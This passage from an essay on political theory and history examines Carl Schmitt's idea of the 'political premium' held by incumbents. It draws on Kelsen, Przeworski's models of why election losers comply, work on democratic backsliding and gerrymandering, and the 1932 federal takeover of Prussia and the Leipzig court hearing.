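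Schmitt was not always careful about these distinctions. Looking back in old age, he listed the powers of Article 48 among the premiums that a Nazi or Communist chancellor would have received. But the constitution granted those powers expressly, and to the president. If "premium" is to mean more than "power", it is better to count only the latitude in deciding when to use those powers and the obedience a decision receives before anyone has checked it.

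### Why the premium is hard to calculate in a crisis

Schmitt thought the premium could be roughly calculated in calm times but not in abnormal ones. He was talking about the premium itself, although Adair-Toteff takes the remark to be about which side will win a vote. The two are connected, because it is hard to forecast an election without knowing what the government may do to its rivals.

In calm times, vague legal terms become more definite because courts and officials apply them to thousands of similar cases. Prussian law had long made the police responsible for maintaining public safety and order. In 1882 the highest Prussian administrative court ruled that this did not allow the Berlin police to limit the height of buildings to preserve the view of the monument on the Kreuzberg hill, because the police were there to ward off dangers. After decades of such rulings, a lawyer could predict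 fairly well what the police would do and which orders would survive a lawsuit. An opposition party could expect to lose a few meetings to police orders and plan its campaign accordingly.

A crisis raises questions that no court has answered. By 1932 the Nazis had a private army of about 400,000 men, and old rulings about rowdy meetings offered little guidance on whether that made them an illegal party. In April the government banned this army as a danger to the state, and in June a new government allowed the same army again. Both decisions took effect immediately. Officials are also more likely to see danger when violence actually increases, and judges hesitate to overrule them because a wrong decision could lead to deaths.

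This is why Schmitt said that every critical moment endangers the equal chance. A party may conclude that losing an election is too dangerous if it cannot put even a rough limit on what the winner will be able to do to it.

A premium that is easy to calculate can still be large, however. The Special Powers Act of 1922 let Northern Ireland's government ban meetings and publications and imprison people without trial. It was supposed to last a year, but parliament kept renewing it and made it permanent in 1933. Unionists used it mostly against nationalists, who knew quite well what to expect. Schmitt was so interested in the exceptional moment that he paid little attention to predictable advantages like this one, which can do a lot of damage over forty years.

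### The essay of 1978 and "superlegality"

Schmitt (1978) returned to the idea at the age of ninety in *Die legale Weltrevolution* ("The Legal World Revolution"), whose subtitle translates as "Political surplus value as a premium on juridical legality and superlegality". Jokubaitis, in *The Permanent Legal World Revolution*, notes that the essay was Schmitt's last publication and quotes from the English translation that the American journal *Telos* printed in 1987.

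Schmitt was responding to a book by Santiago Carrillo, the leader of the Spanish Communist Party. Carrillo argued that Lenin's violent methods had suited a backward agrarian country but were out of date in industrial societies, where communists should take power by legal means. Schmitt thought Carrillo had learned from Mussolini and Hitler. A revolutionary who enters office legally can use people's habit of obeying the law, which one who seizes the state by force has to overcome.

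In *La revolución legal mundial*, the Spanish version of the essay, Schmitt defines legality as a formula of obedience. The phrase comes from Goethe's comment on Schiller's plays about Wallenstein, a general in the Thirty Years' War. When Wallenstein turned against the Emperor, his officers had to choose between them. In Goethe's account, they chose the Emperor because they had sworn an oath to him, and so did not have to consider which man was right. Schmitt thought legality works the same way in a modern bureaucracy, whose members obey their lawful superior without first asking what he wants to achieve.

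In this essay he lists the premiums differently than he did in 1932. One is prior obedience to every law and official act, which he calls *obéissance préalable*. This roughly covers what he had earlier split into the presumption of legality and immediate enforcement. Another is still interpretation, but he now emphasises the new situations that science, technology and industry keep producing. The third, which is new, is the incumbent's power to distribute the social product, including public posts, contracts and subsidies.

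By adding this, Schmitt adapted the idea to the welfare state, in which a government can reward supporters as well as restrain opponents. But he also made the idea less precise, because giving jobs to friends is ordinary patronage, which parties practised long before there was a theory of legality. The 1932 definition can still cover some patronage. Suppose a statute gives subsidies to newspapers "of public value". A ministry that finds public value mainly in friendly papers is interpreting a vague term, and those papers can spend the money while their rivals challenge the decision in court. If the statute instead pays every paper the same amount per copy sold, the government gains no premium from it, though the papers may still be grateful to the government.

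Schmitt compares the premium to capital, which Karl Marx had described as value that produces more value. A capitalist invests money and gets back more than he put in. An incumbent can use lawful power to create new facts, such as a friendly civil service, that make it easier to keep or enlarge that power. Marx, however, had a theory of where the surplus comes from: the unpaid labour of workers. Schmitt offers no equally developed account, but his definition of legality suggests that the surplus comes from people who obey before checking whether an order is lawful. If so, it shrinks when they check more often or begin to refuse, as it did for Kapp.

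The term "superlegality" comes from the French jurist Maurice Hauriou, who used it in 1923. It means that some rules have greater legal force than ordinary ones, typically because changing them requires a larger majority or the agreement of several bodies. The amendment rules of the Weimar Constitution gave its articles superlegality. Schmitt held that one should ask which political enemy each such obstacle is meant to keep out.

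He compared France with Weimar Germany. In 1884 France added a sentence to its constitutional laws that forbade even proposing to abolish the republican form of government. The wording was abstract, but everyone knew it was aimed at the monarchists and, less directly, at the followers of the Bonapartes. After the murders of Rathenau and the politician Matthias Erzberger, Weimar Germany chose criminal and administrative provisions, including a special court. These laws punished attacks on the republic but left open the possibility that a two-thirds majority could legally restore the monarchy. They were also temporary, and in 1929 parliament no longer had a majority to extend them.

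Superlegality can protect the equal chance or, like the church subsidy, bind later majorities. It can also increase the premium, if the incumbent persuades a constitutional court that the constitution already contains its programme. Schmitt worried that a court with final authority over a constitution's "values" would become the supreme legislator. He thought any party, left or right, could then present its basic values as the demands of progress and compel obedience to them. In the English translation that Jokubaitis quotes, this is the "most incalculable of all premiums"; in the Spanish version, it is the most far-reaching.

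His worry about courts is less convincing than the rest. A court can read its own preferences into words like "dignity", but judges who do not depend on the government for their posts may use the same words to stop the incumbent, which takes away some of its premium. Whether a court adds to the premium or reduces it depends largely on who appoints the judges and how long they serve, and Schmitt says little about either.

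### Whether the premium is unavoidable

Schmitt's strongest claim about the political premiums is that they are "unavoidable", in the wording of the *Telos* translation. If no state can do without them, every parliamentary state gives its incumbents the means to end the equal chance of winning power that is supposed to justify their rule.

Schmitt was right that a working administration needs some discretion, some presumption of legality and some power of immediate enforcement. Without discretion, the legislature would have to describe every dangerous building and every contagious disease in advance. Without any presumption of legality, every parking ticket and tax demand would have to wait until the authorities had proved in court that it was correct. And if no order took effect until the courts had reviewed it, a health officer could not close a restaurant that was poisoning its customers.

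The distinction American lawyers make between rules and standards helps explain why discretion is needed. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, because its content is fixed before anyone drives. "Drive at a safe speed" is a standard, because a police officer or judge has to decide what counts as safe in the particular case. Rules are predictable and leave officials little choice, but they fit badly when circumstances differ from those the lawmakers had in mind. Standards fit such circumstances better, but they give somebody the power to decide what they mean. Writing a good rule takes effort, which is worthwhile for situations that arise every day, like driving, but often not for rare and varied ones.

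The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule use this distinction to explain Schmitt in *Demystifying Schmitt*, a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Carl Schmitt* (2016). They read his claim that no norm can govern the exception to mean that lawmakers cannot foresee what an emergency will require. Detailed rules made beforehand will often be useless or harmful, so the law has to fall back on vague standards that give the executive wide discretion. On this account, abnormal times differ from calm ones because a crisis moves the government from matters where rules work to matters where only standards are available. Its discretion then grows without any change in the law.

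Their explanation shows that some discretion is worth having, but not that incumbents need discretion over everything. Lawmakers may be unable to say in advance what a dangerous situation will look like, but they can still decide who declares it, how long the declaration lasts and which powers it excludes. A statute could set a standard, letting the government take "necessary measures" against an epidemic, and add two rules forbidding any such measure from closing a newspaper or postponing an election by more than thirty days. The rules might occasionally prevent something useful, and whether that is acceptable depends on how one weighs the danger from the epidemic against the danger from the government.

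The same holds for provisional obedience. The health officer has to close the restaurant today because people could die before a court decides. A minister who wants to ban a newspaper can seldom claim that urgency, and when a ban would end only after an election, delay usually harms the opposition more than the public. A legal system can therefore enforce orders against contaminated food immediately but enforce orders against the press only after a judge has ruled.

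Schmitt supported the word "unavoidable" by comparing the advantage that every body of legislation gives to those already in power with *uti possidetis*, an order by which a Roman magistrate let the current possessor of a piece of land keep it while its ownership was in dispute. Without some such rule, neighbours would settle the question by force. But the order did not protect a possessor who had taken the land from his opponent by force or in secret, and a rival who proved ownership could still get the land back. Someone who loses an election because of an unlawful ban usually has no comparable way of recovering what he lost, so a legal order has to intervene earlier to be as fair to political parties as Roman law was to landowners.

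It also matters whether one party holds the whole premium. In the spring of 1932 Brüning's national government had the president's emergency powers behind it, but Social Democrats still ran the Prussian interior ministry and therefore the police in most of Germany. A party that the national government disliked might get fair treatment from the police in Berlin, and one that the Prussian government disliked might get it from national officials. Federalism divided official discretion among rivals without reducing the total, so no single party could use all of it against the others.

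An incumbent who has a premium does not have to use it. Many governments could legally have harassed their opponents but mostly left them alone, out of principle or because they expected to be in opposition themselves one day. Such restraint preserves the equal chance, but less securely than a legal limit would, because an editor who knows that the minister could close the paper may drop the article about pensions without waiting to find out whether he would.

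## Who decides when the chance is being closed

A party that has lawfully won a majority can use it to outlaw its opponents. Schmitt compared this to coming in through an open door and shutting it behind you. Any majority could do it, but the danger was most obvious with the Nazis and the Communists.

If the state lets such a party compete, the party may win and end the equal chance for everyone else. Keeping it out immediately denies that chance to the party and its voters. Someone has to judge how dangerous the party is, and Schmitt thought a parliamentary state had nobody who could do this without destroying the system.

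### Admitting a hostile party or keeping it out

Kelsen would have let such parties compete. The chapter on parties in Baume and Ragazzoni's *Hans Kelsen on Constitutional Democracy* (2026) explains that he never thought a majority could legitimately exclude undesirable parties from elections, even to protect democracy. He regarded the rules of the contest as independent of what the contestants want. He also expected parties to change once they took part, because in parliament they have to deal with other parties and ideas. He thought anyone who excludes a dangerous party in advance assumes that people's beliefs never change.

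The chapter cites the Italian Communist Party, which turned from a revolutionary party into a parliamentary one after the Second World War. But it sat in no national cabinet between 1947 and its dissolution in 1991. Its history shows that a hostile party can change while it waits for power, but we can learn little from it about what the Communists would have done if they had won a majority in 1948. The change Kelsen expected also takes time, and the Nazis went from 2.6 percent of the vote to 18.3 percent in 28 months.

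Kelsen knew he might lose this bet. In 1932 he wrote that a democracy which maintains itself by force against the will of the majority is no longer a democracy, and that its supporters must stay true to their flag even when the ship is sinking. His position lets the majority at one election decide for the voters at every later one, although his own case for majority rule requires majorities to be replaceable.

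In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls allowed exclusion in some cases. He argued that an intolerant group cannot complain if others deny it a liberty that it would deny them, but he did not think this was enough to justify restricting the group. Others may restrict it only when they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security is in danger. Like Kelsen, Rawls hoped that life under a just constitution would make the intolerant more tolerant.

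Under his principle, a state can exclude a party without seeming to contradict itself, because it holds every party to the same standard, which is willingness to give others an equal chance. The standard is hard to apply because nobody can observe beforehand what a party will do after it wins. Some parties hide their plans, while others please their followers with threats they would never carry out.

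Even a good judge would make many mistakes. Suppose 100 parties are accused of wanting to close the chance, ten of them really would close it, and the judge is right about nine in ten parties of each kind. The judge bans nine of the ten dangerous parties, but also nine of the 90 harmless ones, so half of the banned parties are harmless.

A ban is also hard to time. A party with 2 percent of the vote is easy to ban, but there is little reason to do so. By the time a party has a third of the vote, the danger may be real, but a state that bans it then tells a third of the voters that they cannot win by voting. In July 1932 the Nazis and the Communists together won just over half of the vote, so banning both would have excluded a majority of voters.

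### The incumbent, a neutral third party, or nobody

The incumbent usually knows most about a hostile party, because the police report to it. But it also gains most from banning the party, and it gains more as the party becomes more popular. It may still sincerely believe that the party is a threat. The historian Richard Hofstadter observed that governments normally regard organised opposition as subversive (quoted by the political scientist Adam Przeworski in *How Democracy Works*, a chapter of his 2019 book).

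The political premium makes it hard to correct the incumbent's judgement in time. A banned party, like the publisher of the banned newspaper, may win its case only after the election.

A neutral third party, such as a court or a president, would not be judging its own rival. Schmitt objected that whoever makes the final decision on which parties may compete stands above parliament. The common will would then no longer come from free competition between parties, and the state would no longer be a parliamentary legislative state. He is right by definition, but a third party can have power over the result without being a competitor, as a referee who can disqualify a team does.

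The objection is stronger against the president, whom Schmitt had proposed in 1931 as the guardian of the constitution. The Weimar president had far more power to rule than any court, and he had been elected with the support of some parties against the candidates of others. Kelsen replied in the same year that Schmitt was reviving the nineteenth-century doctrine that the constitutional monarch was a neutral power above the parties.

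If nobody has authority to judge, each side judges for itself. The government accuses the opposition of planning to close the chance, the opposition accuses the government of already closing it, and neither has to accept the other's view. The side that breaks the rules first may then win, especially if it holds office and officials are used to obeying it. Schmitt thought everything would depend on who held lawful power when the parties abandoned the whole system of legality.

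The opposition also makes a poor judge, as a 2021 model by the political scientist Miller shows. In this model, described in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024), voters cannot see whether the incumbent is trying to seize power unlawfully. The opposition gets an imperfect signal and can call on voters to rise against the government. If the uprising succeeds, the opposition takes office, so it has a reason to raise the alarm even when nothing has happened.

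In this model, the incumbent respects the rules only if both sides have a fair chance of winning the next election. An opposition with little hope of winning raises the alarm too often, and the incumbent responds by trying to seize power more often. Democracy can even become less stable when voters are more willing to defend it, because false alarms become more rewarding. These results assume that voters have no better source of information than the opposition. A court or newspaper that both sides trusted would make false alarms much less useful.

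### Whether a court can judge without ruling

Kelsen had such a court in mind. He helped draft the Austrian constitution of 1920, which gave a special court the power to annul statutes. In 1928 he wrote that nobody could rely on parliament to keep itself within the constitution, so an independent body had to annul its unconstitutional acts. He called such a court a negative legislator because it can remove a law but not replace it. In his 1929 book he added that the minority has the greatest interest in this review, since rules about quorums and qualified majorities exist to protect it.

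Such a court has little power to govern. It waits for someone to complain, decides that case and gives its reasons. It has no police or budget. In the invented newspaper case, it could have told the minister to let the paper appear, but it could not have decided pension policy. Schmitt was right that the court has authority over parliament on who may compete, but the parties still decide everything else.

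Schmitt's best reply concerns vague laws. If a statute bans parties that "threaten the democratic order", the judges have to predict what certain politicians would do with power, and their prediction is hardly more a legal judgement than a minister's would be. Kelsen conceded much of this. He thought applying the law always involves some choice, so judging and legislating differ only in degree, and he warned against writing words like "justice" into a constitution for a court to enforce. A judge can more easily rely on the law to decide whether the government held the election on the due date, or whether the police closed a newspaper without a hearing. So a court needs less political judgement to protect the equal chance against an incumbent's particular acts than to decide which parties are too dangerous to admit.

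The court also needs people to obey it. Przeworski argues in *How Democracy Works* that the losing side accepts a ruling if it believes it may win some later case. If the judges are blatantly partisan, the losers stop believing this and see no point in going to court. A court's authority therefore depends, as an election's does, on the losers' hope of winning later.

An incumbent that controls the court removes an obstacle and gains a respected body to confirm that its acts are lawful. A party therefore gains more by capturing a court whose rulings people readily accept. *When Strong Institutions Undermine Strong Democracies* (Helmke and Paine 2022) describes a kind of regime change in which politicians use strong constitutional institutions to hollow out democracy.

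### The chance that losers need

Schmitt and Kelsen disagreed about what entitles a majority to obedience. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), Przeworski asks why the losers in fact obey, since some of them may have guns. He imagines that the toss of a coin, which may be biased, decides whether the incumbents stay or leave. The result doesn't depend on how well anyone has governed, so it represents nobody's will.

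Even so, the losers may accept it. If they have a good enough chance of winning later tosses, and enough to gain from winning, they do better to wait than to fight. The winners may also prefer tossing the coin again to provoking a violent revolt. Each side keeps to the rules as long as it expects the other to, even if neither feels a duty to.

In Przeworski's version, the winner takes more than half of whatever the parties are competing for and the loser gets the rest. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the winner takes everything, so a term in office is worth 1 and a term in opposition 0. Let *d*, the discount factor, be the value of the next term relative to this one. If *d* is 0.8, office next term is worth 80 percent as much as office now. Let *p* be the losers' chance of winning each later election, *q* their chance of succeeding by force, and *c* the losses from fighting.

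If the losers obey, they get nothing this term and have a chance *p* of winning every later one. Together, this is worth *dp* + *d*²*p* + *d*³*p* and so on, which adds up to *dp*/(1 − *d*). If they fight and succeed, they hold office from now on, which is worth 1/(1 − *d*). They succeed with probability *q*, and they pay *c* in any case. So they obey if

*dp*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *q*/(1 − *d*) − *c*.

Suppose *d* is 0.8, *q* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.5. Holding office for good is then worth 5, and fighting is worth 0.3 × 5 − 0.5, which is 1. Obeying is worth 4*p*. The losers therefore obey if *p* is at least 0.25.

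With these numbers, a party obeys if it can expect to win one election in four, so the losers' chance of winning has to be large enough but need not equal the winners'.

The chance of winning elections that the losers need in order to obey depends heavily on *q*. If force would succeed half the time, they need an even chance. If it would succeed seven times out of ten, they need a 75 percent chance, so an equal chance would not keep them from rebelling. If it would succeed only once in ten attempts, they will obey even with no chance of winning elections. Armed parties can therefore demand better terms than unarmed ones. Anything that changes *q*, perhaps including advanced AI in a government's hands, also changes the chance an opposition needs.

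Przeworski's calculation can prove only so much against Schmitt, because it explains when people will comply, while Schmitt asked what justifies the state's demand for obedience. Nationalists in Northern Ireland mostly obeyed a government they could not vote out, partly because they were too weak to overthrow it, but their weakness did not make that government just. Someone may therefore still hold that the state owes every party equal treatment, but this claim needs its own moral argument, for instance that officials have no right to favour one citizen's opinion over another's.

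Equal treatment also has a practical advantage, because nobody can observe *p*. One supporter of the opposition may put it at 30 percent and another at 15, and a revolt is unlikely to succeed unless many people rise at once. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2011) analyses a similar problem, in which citizens who see different signs of how well a government is performing find it hard to coordinate a credible threat of protest. A fixed electoral calendar and known rules help them, because everyone notices when the government suspends an election or blatantly rigs it.

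A rule that the police must treat all parties alike can work in the same way. People can see that the police allowed one party's rally and banned another's on the same square, even if they can't tell how the ban affected anyone's chance of winning. So a party may do well to insist on equal treatment even if it needs only a sufficient chance. But the rule gives no clear warning when officials can find a plausible reason for each ban, as they often can under vague laws.

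### What the calculation leaves out

Assuming that the losers get nothing in opposition overstates how readily they would rebel. Suppose their rights and the compromises they win in parliament are worth 0.2 per term, and they would lose both if they rebelled and failed. Obeying is then worth 0.2 × 5, or 1, even if they never win an election, and fighting is worth the same. A party with secure rights and some influence may therefore accept permanent defeat, as Kelsen hoped when he stressed compromise.

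Przeworski gives some evidence that influence between elections matters. In data that the political scientist Sebastian Saiegh collected for 783 country-years, democratic legislatures passed 76 percent of the bills their governments proposed. Riots were more common where legislatures passed almost none or almost all of these bills. Przeworski concludes that institutions contain conflict best when the government can govern but the opposition has a real say. Other differences between the countries could also explain the pattern.

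The calculation treats a party as a single person, but leaders cannot always control their followers. Przeworski recalls the French Communist leader Maurice Thorez's 1936 remark that one has to know how to end a strike. Even if a party's leaders want to wait, some of its members may start shooting. The calculation also overstates what rebels gain by winning, because they can face a rebellion of their own once they are in power.

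People do not know *q* either. Przeworski thinks elections help them estimate it, because the votes show who would resist and over what. If all citizens were equally strong and equally well armed, the vote would be a fair forecast of how a civil war would end, but it is a poor forecast where a small professional army can defeat a large crowd.

Most importantly, the losers in the calculation can count on another election. Schmitt doubted exactly this.

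### Why each side wants to hold office first

The winners can make a similar calculation about whether to keep holding elections. Suppose that if an incumbent cancels all later elections, the opposition fights and again has a 0.3 probability of winning. Suppose the fighting also lowers the incumbent's payoff by 1, since it has more to lose. Cancelling elections is then worth 0.7 × 5 − 1, or 2.5. Holding them is worth 1 for the present term plus 4*p*, where *p* is now the incumbent's chance of winning each later election. The incumbent holds elections if *p* is at least 0.375.

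A party that expects to win 30 percent of elections will therefore wait in opposition, where a 25 percent chance of winning is enough for it to accept elections, but will cancel them if it gets into office. Brüning had warned of such a party. So good behaviour in opposition is weak evidence of what a party will do in government, which is a problem for Kelsen's hope that taking part will tame it.

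Under these numbers, if either of two parties may at some point hold office, each needs at least a 37.5 percent chance, so neither can have more than 62.5 percent. This restores part of the equal chance Schmitt asked for, since the parties' chances can differ, but not by a lot.

Przeworski reports two facts that fit the idea that an expectation of taking turns in power keeps the peace. Democracies are more likely to fall when one party holds over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. They are most stable when the head of government changes more often than once every five years but less often than once every two. Neither fact proves the idea. A party with two-thirds of the seats can often amend the constitution, which is dangerous for other reasons.

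Distrust can make evenly matched rivals break the rules. Suppose each party has a 50 percent chance of winning an election. If they trust each other, holding elections is worth 3 to the incumbent, more than the 2.5 it would get by cancelling them. Now suppose the incumbent is certain that its rival would cancel elections after its first victory. If the incumbent lost, it would have to fight from opposition, which is worth only 1. That lowers the value of holding elections to about 2.33, which is less than 2.5, so the incumbent cancels them first.

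An incumbent is seldom certain whether its rival would cancel elections. With an even chance of winning, it can tolerate up to a 75 percent probability that the rival would. If its chance of winning is only 40 percent, it acts first once that probability exceeds about 24 percent. Weaker parties are therefore more easily frightened into closing the chance, and their rivals know this.

The economist Thomas Schelling described the same kind of fear in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder with a gun comes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has one. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other might, and knowing that the other has the same thought makes him more likely to shoot. In politics the two sides have more time, but their precautions are easy to misread. A government that fears a coup appoints loyal police chiefs, the opposition sees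 this as preparation for a ban and expands its militia, and the expansion gives the government more reason to fear a coup.

Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* explains that when democracy works well, people can predict the rules but not the results of future elections. When distrust sets in, people no longer know which rules will apply next year, but they become fairly sure that whoever is in office will win. A party that believes this has a strong reason to be in office when the rules stop working, even if it doesn't want to change them.

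Przeworski also explains why rivals cannot avoid the danger by agreeing to divide everything between them once and for all. No agreement can cover every situation, so someone has to decide about whatever it leaves out. Przeworski calls the power to make those decisions residual control. He argues that a dictator who had it could not credibly promise to refrain from using it to weaken the others and gain still more power.

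Residual control closely resembles Schmitt's political premium, since both come from questions that the written rules leave open. Schmitt concluded that this extra power threatens the equal chance. Przeworski sees it as the reason to have elections, because if nobody can eliminate it, the safest arrangement is for rivals to take turns holding it. This works only if the party in power cannot use its turn to guarantee that it wins the next one.

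### Advantages that accumulate

The incumbent discussed so far either holds elections or cancels them. Today, most incumbents who close their rivals' chance to win power do so more gradually. In *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities*, Luo and Przeworski (2019) ask why citizens do not stop them in time.

In the model by Grillo and colleagues, an incumbent can take a series of steps, each of which makes it more likely to stay in office even if the voters reject it. The voters value democracy only because it lets them choose better governments. In each period they compare the incumbent with a challenger, who may suit them well or be an extremist. If the challenger is an extremist, keeping the incumbent gives them better policies now but lets its advantage grow. Removing the incumbent gives them a term of bad government but preserves their ability to choose a better one later.

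Very popular incumbents take every step because voters knowingly let them, which Luo and Przeworski call "populism". Very unpopular incumbents also take every step, because voters would reject them whoever the challenger was and they can stay in office only by cheating. In the model, this is "polarization". Democracy is safe when opposing politicians are neither very attractive nor very unattractive to citizens, since the incumbent then has support to lose by cheating.

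Luo and Przeworski also find that citizens who want to preserve democracy must allow more appealing incumbents some security in office, which is a further departure from Schmitt's equal chance. An incumbent with a modest advantage, who may lose support by reaching for more, can be less dangerous than one who expects to lose a perfectly fair election. How modest the advantage must be depends on how well voters can tell one kind of step by the incumbent from another. In the model, voters see quite clearly what each step does.

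The earlier obedience calculation shows how gradual steps can also avoid a revolt. Suppose the opposition would win half of all fair elections, and each step by the incumbent cuts the opposition's remaining chance by a fifth. After three steps its chance is about 26 percent, which is still enough for it to obey if it expects no more steps. The fourth step lowers its chance to about 20 percent, below the 25 percent it needs to obey, so it should now rebel.

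But the incumbent may have replaced the army's commanders in the meantime. If this has lowered the chance that force would succeed from 30 to 20 percent, the opposition will still obey with as little as a 12.5 percent chance of winning elections. Nobody ever rebels, although the opposition has lost more than half of its original chance of winning elections. An outside judge who waited for signs of revolt would never have intervened.

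Schmitt wrote about critical moments, when everyone knows that something decisive is happening. A gradual closing of the chance to win power is in some ways harder to judge, because each step may be small, lawful and defensible, and even people who agree about where the steps are leading may disagree about which of them went too far.

### Retaliation instead of a judge

Two parties may restrain each other without a judge if each can retaliate. *Democracy by Deterrence* (Helmke, Kroeger and Paine, 2021) studies electoral tilting, the use of lawful means to change electoral rules in one's own favour. A constitution can never forbid every such change, but it limits how far each party can go, and these limits determine how much each would suffer if both stopped holding back.

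In the version of the model that Grillo and colleagues set out, each party has an even chance of winning as long as neither tilts the rules. An incumbent that tilts them raises its own chance of staying in office, but from then on both parties tilt them whenever they can. Both hold back if neither could tilt the rules very far and each could tilt them about as far as the other. If one party has more room to tilt them, it has little to fear from retaliation.

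In an example with invented numbers and a discount factor of 0.8, being in office under fair elections is worth 3. If both parties tilt elections so that the incumbent wins 70 percent of the time, being in office is worth about 3.2. Because today's incumbent enjoys the advantage first, retaliation alone would not deter it. But if lawsuits and unrest use up a tenth of the value of office once the tilting starts, that value falls to about 2.9, and the incumbent does better by holding back. If one party can raise its chance of winning to 80 percent while its rival cannot tilt at all, the stronger party gets about 3.6 by tilting, even after the losses from lawsuits and unrest.

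Helmke and colleagues apply the idea to the United States. American constitutional law forbids statutes that openly target voters because of their party, but it permits gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one side. Gerrymandering weakens the influence of voters concentrated in cities. States may also bar people with criminal convictions from voting and require voters to show identification, and both practices disproportionately affect minorities and poorer people. Because minority and urban voters have increasingly supported the Democrats in recent decades, these rules, which look neutral, give Republicans more room to tilt elections and leave them less exposed to retaliation.

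The three political scientists use state-level data to show that the parties' legal opportunities and their strategies have both diverged. They do not claim to have ruled out other explanations, such as a change in what each party's supporters want. Their account is still useful against Schmitt, who thought that the equal chance depended on both sides being loyal to it. Under the conditions they describe, even two disloyal parties would leave it alone as long as each could hurt the other about equally.

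Events in 2025 showed how fragile this restraint is. Texas redrew its congressional districts to gain up to five more seats for Republicans, even though California's governor had threatened to retaliate. California's voters then approved a map meant to gain about as many seats for Democrats. They had to amend the state constitution to do it, because the constitution gave the drawing of districts to an independent commission. Giving that power to a neutral body had protected the opposition within California, but it had also made it harder for the state to retaliate against states that had not done the same.

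## What happened in 1932 and 1933, and what became of Schmitt's remedy

In April 1932 the governing parties of Prussia also rewrote a rule to keep a rival out of office. The state parliament elected the minister-president, who headed the Prussian government. If nobody won an absolute majority in the first ballot, the candidate with the most votes in the second took office. The Social Democrats, the Centre Party and a small liberal party had governed together for most of the republic's life, and they expected to do badly in the election on 24 April. Twelve days before the election, they changed parliament's standing orders to require an absolute majority in the second ballot too. Two days later *Check to Nazi's Hopes* (1932), a report in New Zealand's Taranaki Daily News, said the change had averted the danger of a minority Nazi government.

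The Nazis went from a handful of seats to 162 out of 423, according to *Verordnung des Reichspräsidenten betreffend die Wiederherstellung der öffentlichen Sicherheit und Ordnung* (Messer, 1988), a legal study of that summer's emergency decree on Prussia. Together with the other right-wing parties they had 203 votes, against 163 for the governing parties and 57 for the Communists. Under the old rule, a Nazi could have won the second ballot by 203 votes to 163 if the Communists had abstained. Nobody could win under the new rule, so the cabinet of the Social Democrat Otto Braun stayed on as a caretaker.

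The change did not stop the Nazis from becoming the majority, since any group of parties with 212 seats could still have elected a minister-president or restored the old rule. The Nazis negotiated with the Centre, but they eventually demanded the top post and full control over choosing the cabinet, and the talks failed. Still, the new rule was harder on challengers than on the incumbents, who needed no vote to remain in office. The incumbent ministers had the support of 163 members and were keeping out a candidate who might have had 203.

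This is a case of entrenchment more than of the political premium, because parliament had an express power to write its own standing orders and no official had to stretch a vague term. The premium mattered afterwards, when the caretakers kept control of the police. But they had no majority for a budget, so on 14 July they adopted one by decree, relying on an emergency decree Hindenburg had issued the year before. Braun's cabinet could stay in power in Prussia only as long as the national government allowed it.

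### Nazis and Communists before the police and the courts

Kirchheimer's evidence about the police was directly about discretion. Adair–Toteff reports that he also accused the courts of ruling for the Nazis and against the Communists, who had no neutral tribunal to turn to. Two years earlier, Kirchheimer had made a similar complaint about how the national government treated the German states. When left-leaning Thuringia defied the national government, Berlin sent in troops, removed the state's leaders and ordered a new election, but it reached a gentlemen's agreement with conservative Bavaria over similar defiance.

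Kirchheimer chose his examples and did not count cases. The statistician Emil Julius Gumbel, a pacifist, had counted political murders between 1919 and 1922. He found 354 by the right, of which 326 went unpunished, and 22 by the left, of which 4 went unpunished. His figures are ten years older than Kirchheimer's essay and concern judges more than policemen, but a gap this wide is hard to explain by differences in the evidence.

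In 1930 Prussia forbade its civil servants to belong to either the Nazi or the Communist party. After the national government took over Prussia in July 1932, it lifted the ban for Nazis and kept it for Communists. Different people now held office, but the Nazi party was no more loyal to the constitution than before.

### The takeover of Prussia and the hearing at Leipzig

On 20 July 1932 Papen read the Prussian ministers a presidential decree that made him commissioner for Prussia, in order to restore "public safety and order". Messer's chronology shows how much discretion those words gave him. The national government decided on the takeover on 11 July and set the date the next day. Hindenburg signed the decree undated and let Papen choose when to use it. On 17 July a Nazi march through a left-wing district of Altona ended in a street battle that killed at least 14 people, and the government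 gave the failure of the police there as its reason for acting. Political violence was a serious problem, with 82 deaths in seven weeks by the government's own count, but the government had decided on the takeover six days before the battle in Altona.

Prussia's interior minister, Carl Severing, declared that he would yield only to force, and he yielded when a police officer came to his door. Berlin had about 16,500 uniformed police and the army had few soldiers in the city, but the ministers did not call for resistance. They applied to the constitutional court in Leipzig that evening. The court refused interim relief on 25 July and did not give judgment until 25 October. By then Papen's commissioners had replaced about a hundred senior officials, and a national election had taken place with the Prussian police under new command. The rest of the administration had kept working without interruption.

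At the hearing in October, Arnold Brecht, a senior civil servant, spoke for the deposed government. He opened by quoting Schmitt's passage on the equal chance, as Dinopoulos recounts in *Legalizing Schmitt's "Legality and Legitimacy"*. In it Schmitt argued that a party need keep the chance open only for those who would certainly do the same, and that doing more would be suicidal and violate the principle itself. Brecht also reminded the judges that in August Hindenburg had refused to give Hitler full power, on the ground that the Nazis intended to use it one-sidedly. If that was true, the Prussian parties had good reason not to treat the Nazis like any other party.

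Schmitt, as counsel for the national government, also drew on his book in his reply. He asked who was to decide whether a great movement was illegal. Several armed parties were declaring one another enemies of the state, and he thought only a government independent of them all could decide.

This reply is good only if Papen's government was independent. It did not rest on a party majority, but Papen had legalised the Nazis' private army again in June, partly to win their toleration. He also gained control of most of Germany's police by finding that the Prussian ministers were unfit to run them. Brecht's position is also weak, because any incumbent can claim that its rival would not allow it an equal chance in return, though Brecht could at least cite the Nazis' own announcements. In his closing statement, Schmitt twice called the April rule change a "devious trick". He held the Prussian coalition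 to a strict standard of fairness but let his client decide what counted as an emergency.

The court allowed the deposed ministers to go on representing Prussia in the Reichsrat but left the commissioners in control of the administration and the police.

### The decree of 28 February 1933

Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, as the constitution allowed. Only two other Nazis joined the cabinet, but Wilhelm Frick became national interior minister and Hermann Göring took over the Prussian interior ministry as commissioner. Messer observes that Göring's post let the Nazis themselves define what counted as a danger to public safety.

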